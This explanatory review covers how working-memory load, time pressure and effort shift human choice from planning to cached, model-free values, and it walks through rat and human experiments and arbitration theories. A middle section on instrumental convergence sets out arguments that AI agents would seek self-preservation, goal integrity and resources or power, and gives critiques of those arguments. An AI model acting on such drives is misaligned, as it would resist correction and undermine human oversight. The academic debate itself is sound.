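# Cognitive load, time pressure and stress: when decision-makers fall back on cached values

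## What are cached values, and how do they differ from planning?

People and animals choose in two broad ways. They can plan, which means working out what each available action would lead to and comparing the results, or they can reuse values learned from experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how people, animals and programs learn from reward, call these stored values cached values. A cached value is an estimate of how good an action or situation is, learned from past outcomes, that can be looked up without fresh calculation. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether a crowded working memory, a short deadline or acute stress makes people rely more on cached values. A related problem arises in computer programs that plan, because their designers often limit how much computation they may use for a decision.

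*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, gives the example of a commuter who has driven the same road home for years and can take it without thinking. One day the commuter's partner asks for toilet paper, and the usual road does not pass the shop. The commuter can work out a new route from a mental map of the town, which takes some effort, but on autopilot will follow the usual road and come home without the toilet paper.

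### Learning a stored value

The simplest rule for learning a cached value fits on one line:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the cached value of an action, r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves Q. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Suppose an action has a cached value of 0.5, α is 0.5, and the action brings a reward of 1. The error is 0.5, and adding half of it raises Q to 0.75. If the next attempt brings no reward, Q falls to 0.375. Over many attempts, Q becomes a running average of past rewards in which recent ones count most. It contains no record of individual episodes, what the reward was, or why it came.

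Choosing by cached values is called model-free control because the chooser uses no model of what leads to what. It is a modern form of the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action that brought reward.

Many actions bring reward only several steps later, and waiting to see the whole consequence before learning anything is usually impractical. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the standard solution, in which the learner uses its own prediction at the next step as a stand-in for all the reward still to come. If a move leads to a position that already has a high cached value, the move's value rises at once, before any reward arrives. Value thus spreads backward through a sequence of actions, one step at a time. This method saves computation by using memory, but a cached value reflects what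 an outcome was worth when the chooser last experienced it. If that worth changes, the cached value stays the same until new experience corrects it.

### Working out consequences

Model-based control, or planning, starts from different knowledge. The chooser holds a model of the environment, which gives the probability that each action leads to each next state and how good those states are. The value of an action is then an expected value:

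value of action a = sum over next states s of P(s | a) × V(s)

P(s | a) is the probability of reaching state s after action a, and V(s) is the value of that state, usually the value of the best action available there. An action that leads with probability 0.7 to a state worth 0.8, and otherwise to a state worth 0.2, has a value of 0.62. If the decision-maker learns that the better state has become worthless, recalculating immediately gives 0.06, whereas someone who had only stored the value 0.62 would keep acting on it.

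That flexibility requires more computation. To plan several steps ahead, the decision-maker has to build a tree of possible futures and add up the rewards along its branches. With two actions at each step and two possible results of each, the tree has four branches after one step and over a million after ten. Dolan and Dayan note that the demands on processing and working memory quickly become unrealistic as the tree deepens. Looking up an action's cached value takes the same effort however far ahead the action's consequences lie.

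### Habits, goal-directed actions and the devaluation test

Psychologists drew a version of this contrast long before they had equations for it. By the criteria Dolan and Dayan set out, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the link between the action and its consequence, and if the chooser wants that consequence at the moment of choosing. A habit is a response that a stimulus triggers and that persists when the chooser no longer wants the outcome. The two can look identical from the outside, since a rat may press a lever because it wants food or because the lever itself triggers the response.

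Experimenters distinguish cached values from planning with outcome devaluation, which makes the reward unwanted and then tests whether the animal still works for it. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic study by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with illness while the lever was out of reach. When the rats got the lever back, those with moderate training stopped pressing it, but those with extensive training continued.

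The rats become ill away from the lever, so they never experience pressing followed by sickness, and the cached value of pressing doesn't fall. The final test also runs without food. If pressing still delivered it, a rat that knew nothing about consequences could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and press less for that reason. A rat can therefore hold back only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

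Illness is a crude way to devalue a food, so many laboratories now feed the animal until it is full instead. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to a liquid food before each test. On one day it was the flavor they had earned by pressing a lever, and on another it was a different flavor. Every mouse went through both conditions, so fullness alone could not explain a difference between them. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had earned. A related test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between action and reward by giving the same food whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that tracks consequences then presses less.

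Dolan and Dayan describe human versions of the devaluation test. Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that earned different foods, then let them eat one food until they wanted no more. In a later test without food, people chose the action for that food less often. Tricomi and colleagues found that people with little training remained sensitive to a change in a food's value while people with extensive training did not, as in rats. This effect of training has not been reliable in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which extensive training failed to produce habits, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

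### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one reading per person, at the end of training. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used a two-step task designed to show both kinds of control at work on every trial, and it became the standard way to do this. Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, a participant first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led 70% of the time to one of two second-stage states, marked by different colors, and 30% of the time to the other. There the participant chose between two more options and won money or nothing. The transition probabilities never changed, and the experimenters told participants so. The chances of winning at the four second-stage options drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so participants always had something new to learn.

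Rare transitions distinguish cached values from planning, as one trial shows. The first-stage options are left, which usually leads to pink, and right, which usually leads to blue. Each color has two options in the task, but here it has a single value to keep the arithmetic short. Pink and blue both start at 0.5, as do the cached values of left and right, and the learning rate is 0.5. The participant picks left, lands on blue by a rare transition, and wins 1.

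By the update rule, blue rises to 0.75. A planner now asks which option is more likely to lead back to blue:

left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So the planner switches to right. A model-free chooser uses only the fact that left was followed by a win, so it raises the cached value of left from 0.5 to 0.75, keeps right at 0.5, and picks left again. The same calculation for the other three possible trials shows that the two kinds of control lead to different choices only after a rare transition.

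| After choosing left | Cached values (left, right) | Planned values (left, right) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.675, 0.575 | Both: left |
| Common transition, no win | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.325, 0.425 | Both: right |
| Rare transition, win | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.575, 0.675 | Cached: left. Planned: right |
| Rare transition, no win | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.425, 0.325 | Cached: right. Planned: left |

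The planner in this example also uses stored values. Its value of 0.75 for blue came from the same update rule, and the planner adds the calculation of how to get there.

In the data, model-free control appears as an effect of reward, in which people repeat a first choice that was rewarded, whichever way the transition went. Planning appears as an interaction, in which a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward. Daw and colleagues found both. The effect of reward was positive for 14 of the 17 participants and the interaction for 10. When they fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values, the median participant put 61% of the weight on cached values and 39% on planned ones. Applied to the worked trial, those weights give left about 0.68 and right about 0.57, so a typical participant would have repeated left despite doing some planning. The middle half of the participants put from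 29% to 59% of the weight on planning. Seventeen people are enough to show that the mixture exists, but too few to show much about how common any particular mixture is.

The brain scans indicated that the two systems may not be fully separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had tied to model-free prediction errors, also tracked the values that a planner would compute, and did so more strongly in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help train the cache, so that someone who has once worked out a good move could store the result and later act on it without planning again. Computer scientists had already built this into Dyna, a family of algorithms that update cached values using experiences simulated from a model of the environment. A cached value is one that the chooser doesn't recalculate at the moment of choice, so it can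 come from past planning as well as past rewards.

### Where "habit" and "model-free" come apart

Many researchers treat model-free control as the mathematical version of habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* finds them similar in that both respond to past rewards rather than to current goals. In a devaluation test without food, a purely model-free rat would keep pressing the lever, just as a rat with a habit does.

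A cached value differs from a habit in the strict sense because it falls when rewards stop. Suppose a lever has a cached value of 0.75 and no longer delivers rewards. With a learning rate of 0.5, two unrewarded presses lower the value to about 0.19, and a model-free chooser soon switches to another option. A strict habit is a bond between a stimulus and a response, with no estimate of worth that a missing reward could lower. If repetition strengthens the bond, each unrewarded press might make the next one more likely. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility with two new tasks that separated how often people made a response from how much reward it earned. Frequency alone strengthened the habit. The same participants also did four older tasks, including devaluation tests and a version of the two-step task, and the habit measures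 from the different tasks showed no sign of sharing a common core.

Payoffs in the two-step task drift constantly, whereas habits are thought to need stable conditions. Daw and colleagues designed the task to prevent a trend toward habit over the session, and they saw none. People did tend to repeat their last first-stage choice regardless of reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* treats this sort of tendency as a value-free learning process distinct from model-free learning. People may also carry out a whole sequence of actions as one unit, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* offers evidence that they do this alongside model-free learning.

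If a stressed or distracted person's behavior in the two-step task moves toward the model-free pattern, that is evidence about cached values. Treating it as evidence about habit in the everyday sense as well requires a separate argument.

### Means, ends and instrumental drives

Planning assigns value to means as well as to ends. An agent values a terminal (or final) goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to bring about something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental ones, because some means serve almost any end. He calls this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that continues to exist can do more for its goal, whether that goal is curing a disease or counting grains of sand. The shared instrumental goals he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present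 goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, although filing them serves nearly everyone's goals. Here, an instrumental drive means a tendency to seek something useful for many goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. The term applies whether the agent works out the usefulness each time or has the tendency already stored.

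Philosophers disagree about how well instrumental convergence predicts what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would help with many goals from his claim that many agents will pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals an observer knows nothing about, and concludes that power is a convergent goal in that setting.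 But we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants, so the result predicts behavior best for agents within reach of near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection is strongest for an agent with several values to weigh. Bostrom's argument has a different gap when an agent has little time to weigh anything. In his account, an agent comes to value its survival by planning, reasoning from ends to means, and he expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing such reasons. If an agent no longer has time to plan, the argument alone does not show that it will keep seeking survival or resources unless it has already stored those tendencies.

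For people as for machines, it is unclear what replaces planning when planning becomes demanding. In the human experiments, a person who plans less might rely more on cached values, repeat their last choice, or choose more erratically.

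## Why would anyone short of time or memory rely on stored values?

Arbitration is the process that determines how much a choice depends on planning and how much on cached values. The main theories of arbitration agree that using a cached value is often sensible when finding a better answer is too demanding. They disagree about what makes this demanding, so they make different predictions about people who are in a hurry, people who are holding a lot in memory, and people who find a problem hard.

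### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that a chooser relies on planning or on cached values, whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. In their model, each produces a probability distribution over an action's value, and the value from the narrower distribution determines the choice. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, not risk. A lever known to deliver a reward half the time is risky, but its value is not uncertain.

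Cached values can be inaccurate because they rest on limited experience, some of it out of date. Planning makes better use of a few observations, because one new fact about an outcome changes the value of every action that leads there, so it is more certain than caching early in training. But in practice planners take shortcuts, such as exploring only some branches of the search tree. Daw and colleagues treat the resulting errors as noise that accumulates with each step of the search, whereas looking up a cached value adds almost no noise.

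Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a cached value has a variance (a measure of how widely the estimate might miss) of 0.020, while a planned value has a variance of 0.010 plus 0.004 for each step of search. A decision-maker who uses the value with the lower variance will rely on a two-step plan, at 0.018, but not a three-step plan, at 0.022. Now suppose a second task occupies working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information, and doubles the variance added by each step. The two-step plan's variance rises to 0.026, so the decision-maker uses the cached value instead.

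In simulations, this rule reproduced the main results from devaluation experiments with rats. After long training, cached values controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food. Planning still controlled the next action, going to the food tray, though the evidence for that difference in rats is weaker. When two actions earned two different foods, experience was spread over more actions, so cached values stayed uncertain and planning kept control of both steps. Daw and colleagues also predicted that heavier cognitive demands should discourage search. On their account, this shift is rational because both systems pursue the same reward and the chooser uses the one likely to be more accurate.

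However, the theory does not account for the time planning takes. If planning is slightly more certain than the cached values, it determines the choice no matter how long it takes, so time pressure matters only to the extent that it makes planning less accurate.

### Weighing the gain from planning against the time it takes

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put the price of time at the center. Their rule is to plan only if

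expected gain from planning > average reward per second × seconds of planning

The right-hand side is an opportunity cost, the reward that someone could have collected in the same time by acting quickly on cached values. The left-hand side counts only information that would change the choice, so learning that the preferred action is better than expected adds nothing to it.

Suppose cached values favor action A over action B. With probability 0.8 they are right, and planning would only confirm A. With probability 0.2 the world has changed, so that A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.9, and planning would move the choice to B. The expected gain is

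0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.12

Suppose planning takes 2 seconds and improves the expected reward by 0.12. If each second is worth 0.04, the time is worth 0.08 and planning is better. If each second is worth 0.08, the time is worth 0.16 and it is better to choose A without planning, even though A is the wrong choice one time in five. The two policies are equally good when a second is worth 0.06.

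Scarcity can change either the expected gain from planning or the value of the time planning takes. Acute stress may work partly by signaling that each second has become more valuable. A crowded working memory more plausibly lowers the gain. If a distracted person detects the change only half the time and otherwise stays with A, the expected gain falls to 0.06, and planning is no longer worthwhile even at the lower value per second. A hard deadline can rule out planning whatever a second is worth, because a person with one second left cannot finish a two-second plan.

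A chooser who had to plan to decide whether planning was worthwhile would save no time or effort. Keramati and colleagues avoid this problem by using the cache to estimate the gain from planning. The cache stores a probability distribution for each action's value. If the distributions for the best two actions overlap heavily, knowing the true values could easily change the choice, so the expected gain is high. Once the distributions have separated, the expected gain is close to zero.

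When the food lost its value after 40 training trials, the simulated rat in Keramati and colleagues' model became much less likely to press the lever. The probability fell sharply to 50%, the same as for the alternative action. After 240 trials, the rat at first kept pressing as before, because the expected gain from planning had fallen below the reward it would lose by taking time to plan. As the simulated test went on without food, the average reward fell until the rat would lose so little by taking that time that it returned to planning. The model also implies that a rat choosing between two equally good foods will keep planning however long it is trained, because the two value distributions never separate. Keramati and colleagues point to a rat experiment with that result, and predict that habits would form if one food were clearly better. In the uncertainty theory, the value of the other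 food does not affect which system controls the choice.

The model's weakest assumption is that planning always gives the exact answer. It also estimates the gain from planning from the cache alone, so telling someone about the task makes their planning more accurate without changing the estimate. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a February 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, still lists both relative uncertainty and the balance of time against accuracy as possible bases for choosing between planning and cached values. It also describes a compromise, plan-until-habit, in which people simulate a few steps and use cached values for the rest.

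### Planning as effort

People may avoid planning even when they have plenty of time. In the review that gave the example of the commuter, Kool and colleagues propose that planning has an intrinsic cost, which reflects the time it takes and the other tasks that could have used the same mental capacity. People tend to choose tasks that demand less mental control, but will take on harder ones if the reward is large enough. On this view, people should rely more on cached values when planning takes more effort, even if they have ample time and memory.

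In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested that prediction in four online experiments with about 100 people each. On easy trials, participants chose one of three spaceships, each of which always flew to a different planet, and collected points there. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations, each leading to a pair of ships, and then chose a ship. Both kinds of trial led to the same planets, whose points drifted over time, so a planner on a hard trial had to look one step further for the same reward. The experiments could detect planning because a planner who finds many points on the red planet can use that knowledge from any starting point, whereas cached values rise only for the actions that led there.

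The table gives the average weight on planning, where 1 would be pure planning.

| Experiment | Main change | Time per choice | Weight, easy trials | Weight, start of hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic design | 2 seconds | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | More training, probe trials added | 10 seconds | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Planning no longer earned more | 2 seconds | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 4 | As 3, with probe trials | 10 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

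In every experiment, people planned less at the start of hard trials. In the first experiment, the weight returned to 0.71 at the second choice on hard trials, when people had only the ship left to choose. More time and training raised planning on both kinds of trial but did not remove the gap between them.

The probe trials tested whether people planned less because they were unable to or because they were unwilling. Each probe showed a 200-point diamond on one planet and nothing on the others. The usual maximum was 9 points. In experiment 2, participants took the right first step on 92% of easy probes and 88% of hard ones, and the 54 people who got every probe right still planned less on ordinary hard trials. Kool and colleagues conclude that unwillingness was at least part of the reason.

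That conclusion is reasonable, but the probes are a weaker check than they appear. Each person saw only six probes of each kind, and someone who succeeds 90% of the time would get all six right slightly more than half the time. Probes are also easier than ordinary hard trials, because they require finding a path to one named planet rather than comparing the best planets reachable from each station.

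Complexity does not always push people away from planning. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which participants tended to plan more as the task grew more complex, and resorted to model-free control only when complexity and uncertainty about the task's states were both high. The two results are compatible if "complexity" covers both a deeper decision tree, which makes planning harder, and a larger set of actions, which makes planning more useful because people have less experience behind each cached value.

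How much people plan also depends on what they gain from it. Kool and colleagues found less planning in experiment 4, where it brought no extra reward, than in experiment 2, where it did. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) had already shown that relying more on planning does not earn more money in the original two-step task either. Someone who stops planning in that task under pressure therefore loses almost nothing, so the change alone is poor evidence that pressure has made them worse at choosing.

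### Departing from a simple routine

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) ask instead how an agent can apply what it learned on old tasks to new ones. Their solution, which comes from data compression, is for the agent to keep a simple routine that captures most of what has worked before and depart from it only where the extra reward justifies it.

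In their model, the agent has two policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A simple default policy summarizes past behavior, and a more capable control policy determines what the agent does. Training maximizes

reward − λ × (complexity of the default + departure of control from the default)

Both quantities in brackets are description lengths, the number of bits needed to write a policy down, and λ is the penalty per bit. The departure term is the number of extra bits needed to describe the control policy to someone who already has the default.

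In the earlier example, the world has changed so that A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.9, but the default policy dates from before the change and picks A 90% of the time. If the default stays fixed, the best control policy gives each action a probability proportional to its default probability × 2^(value/λ). The agent then picks B 88% of the time when λ is 0.1, 47% when it is 0.2, and 24% when it is 0.4. If a deadline or a second task works like a rise in λ, which is an inference from the theory, behavior should move gradually back toward the default, without a switch from one system to another.

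This theory predicts that people will fall back on a default policy that is simple and familiar, which may or may not favor the action with the highest cached value. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should go to. The default policy learned to ignore the cue, and when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control policy, the agent always went to the goal that had come up more often in training. In a variant of the two-step task, the control policy showed planning and the default showed the model-free pattern, but only under carefully chosen settings. Across a wider range of settings, either policy could show planning, model-free choice or plain repetition.

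### Learning when to plan

If people calculated the value of thinking before each choice, the calculation would use up much of the time they save by not thinking. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people instead learn from experience how useful mental effort has been in each kind of situation, and rely on that stored estimate. The decision whether to plan would then itself depend on a cached value. Their model fits five experiments on attention and on suppressing automatic responses, but none of these involved planning.

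Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, looked for this sort of learning in a planning task. They analyzed data from 140 psychology students, who chose between two spaceships on each of two starting screens. Each screen had its own pair of ships, but both pairs led to the same two planets. Repeating a rewarded choice works well enough when the same screen keeps coming back, but when the screen switches, a participant has to work out which of the new ships leads to the planet that just gave a reward. One group saw the same screen again on 80% of the first 125 trials, and the other saw a switch on 80%. Nobody told them about the difference. Both groups then did the same 125 test trials, half repeats and half switches.

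During the test, the average weight on planning was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent switches and 0.67 in the group that had seen frequent repeats. The second group was also more inclined to repeat a choice regardless of reward. The difference in planning was moderate and appeared only in the fitted model. The groups did not differ reliably in a simpler analysis of how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad surprise.

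If the result holds up, people carry over how much they plan from one situation to the next. Someone newly under pressure might then keep planning at the old rate for a while, and someone used to pressure might still skip planning after it lifts. Applying the result to pressure is a guess, because Held and colleagues varied how useful planning was, not how much time or memory people had.

### Three ways scarcity could change a choice

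In the theories based on uncertainty and on time, the cache supplies the value whenever planning does not, so its influence grows as planning withdraws. Real people need not behave that way, and the usual statistics can hide the difference. The standard analysis of the two-step task combines the two kinds of value:

combined value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

Here w is the weight on planning, and β sets how consistently the person picks the option with the higher combined value. At β = 0 they choose at random. Planning therefore influences choice with strength β × w, and cached values do so with strength β × (1 − w).

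Suppose both strengths start at 4, so w is 0.5. The table shows three changes that scarcity might cause, each lowering w to 0.33. The last two columns use the two winning trials from the worked example of the two-step task, one with a rare transition and one with a common transition. Cached values favor left in both trials, but planning favors left only after the common transition.

| Effect of scarcity | Planning strength | Cache strength | w | Chooses left when the two conflict | Chooses left when the two agree |
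|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 65% | 80% |
| Planning weakens, cache unchanged | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 69% | 77% |
| Cache gains strength | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 83% | 92% |
| Both weaken, choice becomes noisier | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 60% | 65% |

People shift toward cached values in absolute terms only when the cache's influence on their choices grows. When planning alone weakens, choices look somewhat more model-free because less planning opposes the cache. When both weaken, choices become more random, yet w, the relative weight on planning, falls by the same amount.

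If an analysis holds β, the measure of how random choices are, constant, any strength that planning loses is automatically assigned to the cache. Kool and colleagues' main analysis of their first experiment had this limitation, so they also tried letting β differ between the stages of the task. The weight on planning still fell from 0.70 on easy trials to 0.49 at the start of hard ones, so a change in randomness alone does not explain the result. But β also differed between those two points, so it remains unclear whether the cache itself grew stronger.

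## Does a second task that fills working memory push people toward stored values?

A planner in the two-step task has to keep in mind which color the last choice led to, whether that transition was common or rare, whether a win followed, and how often the options under each color have won. Someone choosing by cached values needs only a current value for each symbol. So if planning depends on working memory, a second task that fills it should weaken planning and leave choice by cached values mostly unaffected.

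### The dual-task experiment

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Curse of Planning* by adding a demanding second task to some trials of a two-step task. Participants relied more on model-free control on those trials. On the other trials, they relied on both model-free and model-based control, according to the summary in *Psychological Science*, which published the study.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) later used the same kind of task in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*. Two numbers of different physical sizes appear above the symbols at the first choice, for instance a large 2 on the left and a small 6 on the right. The participant makes both choices, sees whether they brought a reward, and only then reads the word SIZE or VALUE. In this example, the correct answer is left for SIZE and right for VALUE. Participants therefore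 have to keep both facts in working memory throughout the trial, and they have a reason to do so because correct answers earn money.

Otto and colleagues mixed loaded and unloaded trials. Participants who planned on unloaded trials must have learned which symbol usually leads to which color, so load did not simply stop them from understanding the task. The balance between planning and cached values shifted from trial to trial with the load.

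Response times can help show whether people under load stop planning or keep planning but do it badly. In *The Curse of Planning*, the time people took to choose reflected how much computation their strategy required. Planning badly should take as long as planning well, so this result suggests that people under load changed their strategy. It doesn't show whether they judged planning to be a poor use of limited working memory or were unable to plan. Either way, the change probably reduced their earnings very little, because Kool and colleagues showed that planning earns almost nothing extra in the original two-step task.

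Later researchers have mostly treated the finding as established. Held and colleagues list cognitive load among the known influences on the balance between the two kinds of control, and *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making* extends the idea to distraction by people's own thoughts.

### Less planning, or a stronger cache?

"Increased reliance" on cached values could mean that scarce working memory weakens planning, strengthens the cache, or weakens both. The first day of the experiment by Economides and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities because they measured the influences of planning and the cache separately, as well as the ratio between them.

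The study's first group, 22 healthy adults, alternated between blocks of 128 trials without the second task and blocks of 64 trials with it, for four blocks in all. Load lowered the weight on planning by an average of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). Participants' choices also became less consistent.

Economides and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how strongly each of the last three trials pushed the next choice toward what a planner would choose and toward what a model-free chooser would choose. Under load, the planning coefficient fell by 0.22 for the most recent trial and by 0.19 for the trial before it. A coefficient of 0.22 would move an otherwise even choice from 50% to about 55%, so load weakened planning modestly.

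The model-free coefficients did not change reliably. The researchers were surprised to detect no model-free influence at all in the loaded trials. They drew no strong conclusion from this, which seems right, since there were half as many loaded trials as unloaded ones and an influence could have gone undetected. But nothing in these data suggests that cached values gained influence. Load made people plan less and choose more randomly, so the combined influence of planning and cached values shrank, and cached values made up a larger share of it.

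### Three days of practice

Most laboratory studies of planning test people who are new to the task. Economides and colleagues suspected that load disrupts reasoning with an unfamiliar model but might not disrupt reasoning with a familiar one. They had a second group of 23 people practice the two-step task alone for two days, 256 trials a day, and added the number task on the third. In this group, the weight on planning was about the same with and without load.

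Trained participants did not protect their planning by neglecting the numbers. They answered 83.2% of the number questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the first group on its first day, when that group was equally new to the numbers.

The first group continued with both kinds of trial for three days. The table gives the group's average weight on planning relative to its unloaded trials on day 1, calculated from the differences that Economides and colleagues report.

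| Day | Without the number task | With the number task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (baseline) | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.11 | +0.20 |

Practice raised planning a little on ordinary trials and much more on loaded ones. Taken literally, the last row means that by day 3 people planned more with the distraction than without it. That is hard to believe, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the weights, which come from a model fitted to small blocks of noisy choices. The regression supports a more cautious conclusion, that planning did not differ reliably between loaded and unloaded trials on day 3. This group also got better at the number task, reaching 89.5%, so its load may have become lighter. The group that did the number task only on day 3 is a cleaner test.

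Practice protected the balance between planning and cached values, but trained participants still chose worse under load. In the trained group that was new to the numbers, load made choices more random and lowered the learning rate, so the latest reward counted for less. Suppose planning and cached values each influence choice with strength 4, and load cuts the overall consistency of choice by a quarter. Both strengths fall to 3, but the weight on planning stays at 0.5. A researcher who looks only at the weight will find no effect, although the person now follows their plans less closely.

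### What practice might change

Economides and colleagues offer several explanations. The brain may come to do the planning calculation more efficiently, or in regions that the number task doesn't use. Or the calculation may stay just as demanding while the tasks that support it get easier, such as recognizing the symbols, remembering what happened on the last trial and recalling which second-stage options have been good. In that case, load on the first day disrupted those supporting tasks rather than the calculation itself.

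Their remaining suggestion is that trained participants may do the planning calculation at the end of each trial and store the answer. In the worked trial of the two-step task, a planner's values after the rare transition and the win were 0.575 for left and 0.675 for right. Someone who does this calculation straight away can store both numbers and forget the reward. At the next choice, they only have to look up which number is higher to pick the right-hand option, as a planner would.

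If this explanation is correct, trained people under load were still choosing by cached values, and those values were good because planning had produced them, as Daw and colleagues suggested it might. The two-step task cannot distinguish this from planning at the moment of choice, because both produce the same pattern of switching after rare transitions. However, the number question arrives right after the reward, so people would have to do the sum at about the same time, which may be difficult.

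The theories of arbitration can explain this result fairly easily. In the earlier made-up example for the uncertainty theory, load raised the variance of a two-step plan to 0.026, above the cache's 0.020. If practice halves the noise per step, the plan's variance under load falls back to 0.018 and planning keeps control. The theories based on time and effort can explain the result if practice makes planning quicker or less effortful.

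Long training had the opposite effect on the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. The lever went on producing the same food, so a stored value stayed accurate and the rats had little reason to plan. In the two-step task the payoffs drift all the time, so values cached from reward alone are always somewhat out of date. Practice there therefore makes planning easier without making it unnecessary. The experiment doesn't show that any expert plans well while distracted, because an expert in a stable setting may have stopped planning long ago.

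The transition probabilities also stayed fixed, and three days of practice gave people a familiar model of one small environment. If the probabilities had changed on day 3, so that left usually led to blue, trained participants would have had to revise their model while holding two numbers in mind, and they might well have lost their advantage over beginners.

### Load also disrupts the filling of the cache

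The theories of arbitration treat cached values as the undemanding fallback. Looking up a value may well be undemanding, but learning it seems to be more demanding.

Ham, McDougle and Collins, in *Dual Effects of Dual-Tasking on Instrumental Learning*, studied this in a task without planning. Students saw an image and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys was correct for it. People learn this partly by remembering, for example, that the left key worked for the carrot a few seconds ago, which is quick but limited by working memory capacity. They also build up a cached value for each key more slowly, over many trials. Each block had two, three or six images. Working memory can cover most of the learning with two images but not with six, and a computational model can use the difference to estimate how much each process contributes.

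In three experiments with 95 students in total, Ham and colleagues found that doing the number task at the same time disrupted reinforcement learning, even after they had separated out the contribution of working memory. If load only blocked the memory process, this slow learning of values should have continued undisturbed.

In the first experiment, loaded and unloaded trials lasted equally long, which left longer pauses between the unloaded ones. The second matched the pauses instead. The third compared two versions of the number task. In one, people held the numbers in mind while they learned, and in the other, the whole number task came between learning trials. This comparison can separate the effect of a full working memory from the effect of switching between tasks. Each experiment ended with a surprise test on all the earlier images, without feedback. By then, working memory would have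 lost most of the answers, so the test mainly reflects what slow learning had stored.

With a lower learning rate, cached values adjust more slowly when rewards change. Suppose an action that used to give no reward starts to give a reward of 1 every time. After three tries, its cached value is about 0.88 with a learning rate of 0.5, but about 0.49 with a rate of 0.2. The effect of load therefore depends on when it arrives. Someone who becomes distracted after learning in calm conditions has better values to fall back on than someone who was distracted from the start.

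*Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, a brain imaging study by Collins, Ciullo and colleagues, found larger reward prediction errors under higher load. This seems to point the other way, since prediction errors drive the learning of cached values. One explanation is that working memory normally supplies part of the expectation. Someone who remembers that a key just earned a reward expects it to do so again, so the next reward produces only a small error. Without that memory, the same reward produces a bigger one. A bigger error signal need not mean faster learning overall, as the next experiment shows.

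### Slower and noisier, but no more instinctive

Park, Doh and colleagues (2023), in *The neurocognitive role of working memory load when Pavlovian motivational control affects instrumental learning*, scanned people's brains during a learning task with four images. For each image, participants had to learn whether to press a button or hold back. Two images offered a chance to win money, and the other two a chance to avoid losing it.

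People find some of these combinations easier than others. They tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a loss, even when that is the wrong response. Psychologists call this tendency Pavlovian bias. It takes even less computation than using an action's cached value, because the response is already set. If load pushes people toward the least demanding way of choosing, it should strengthen this bias.

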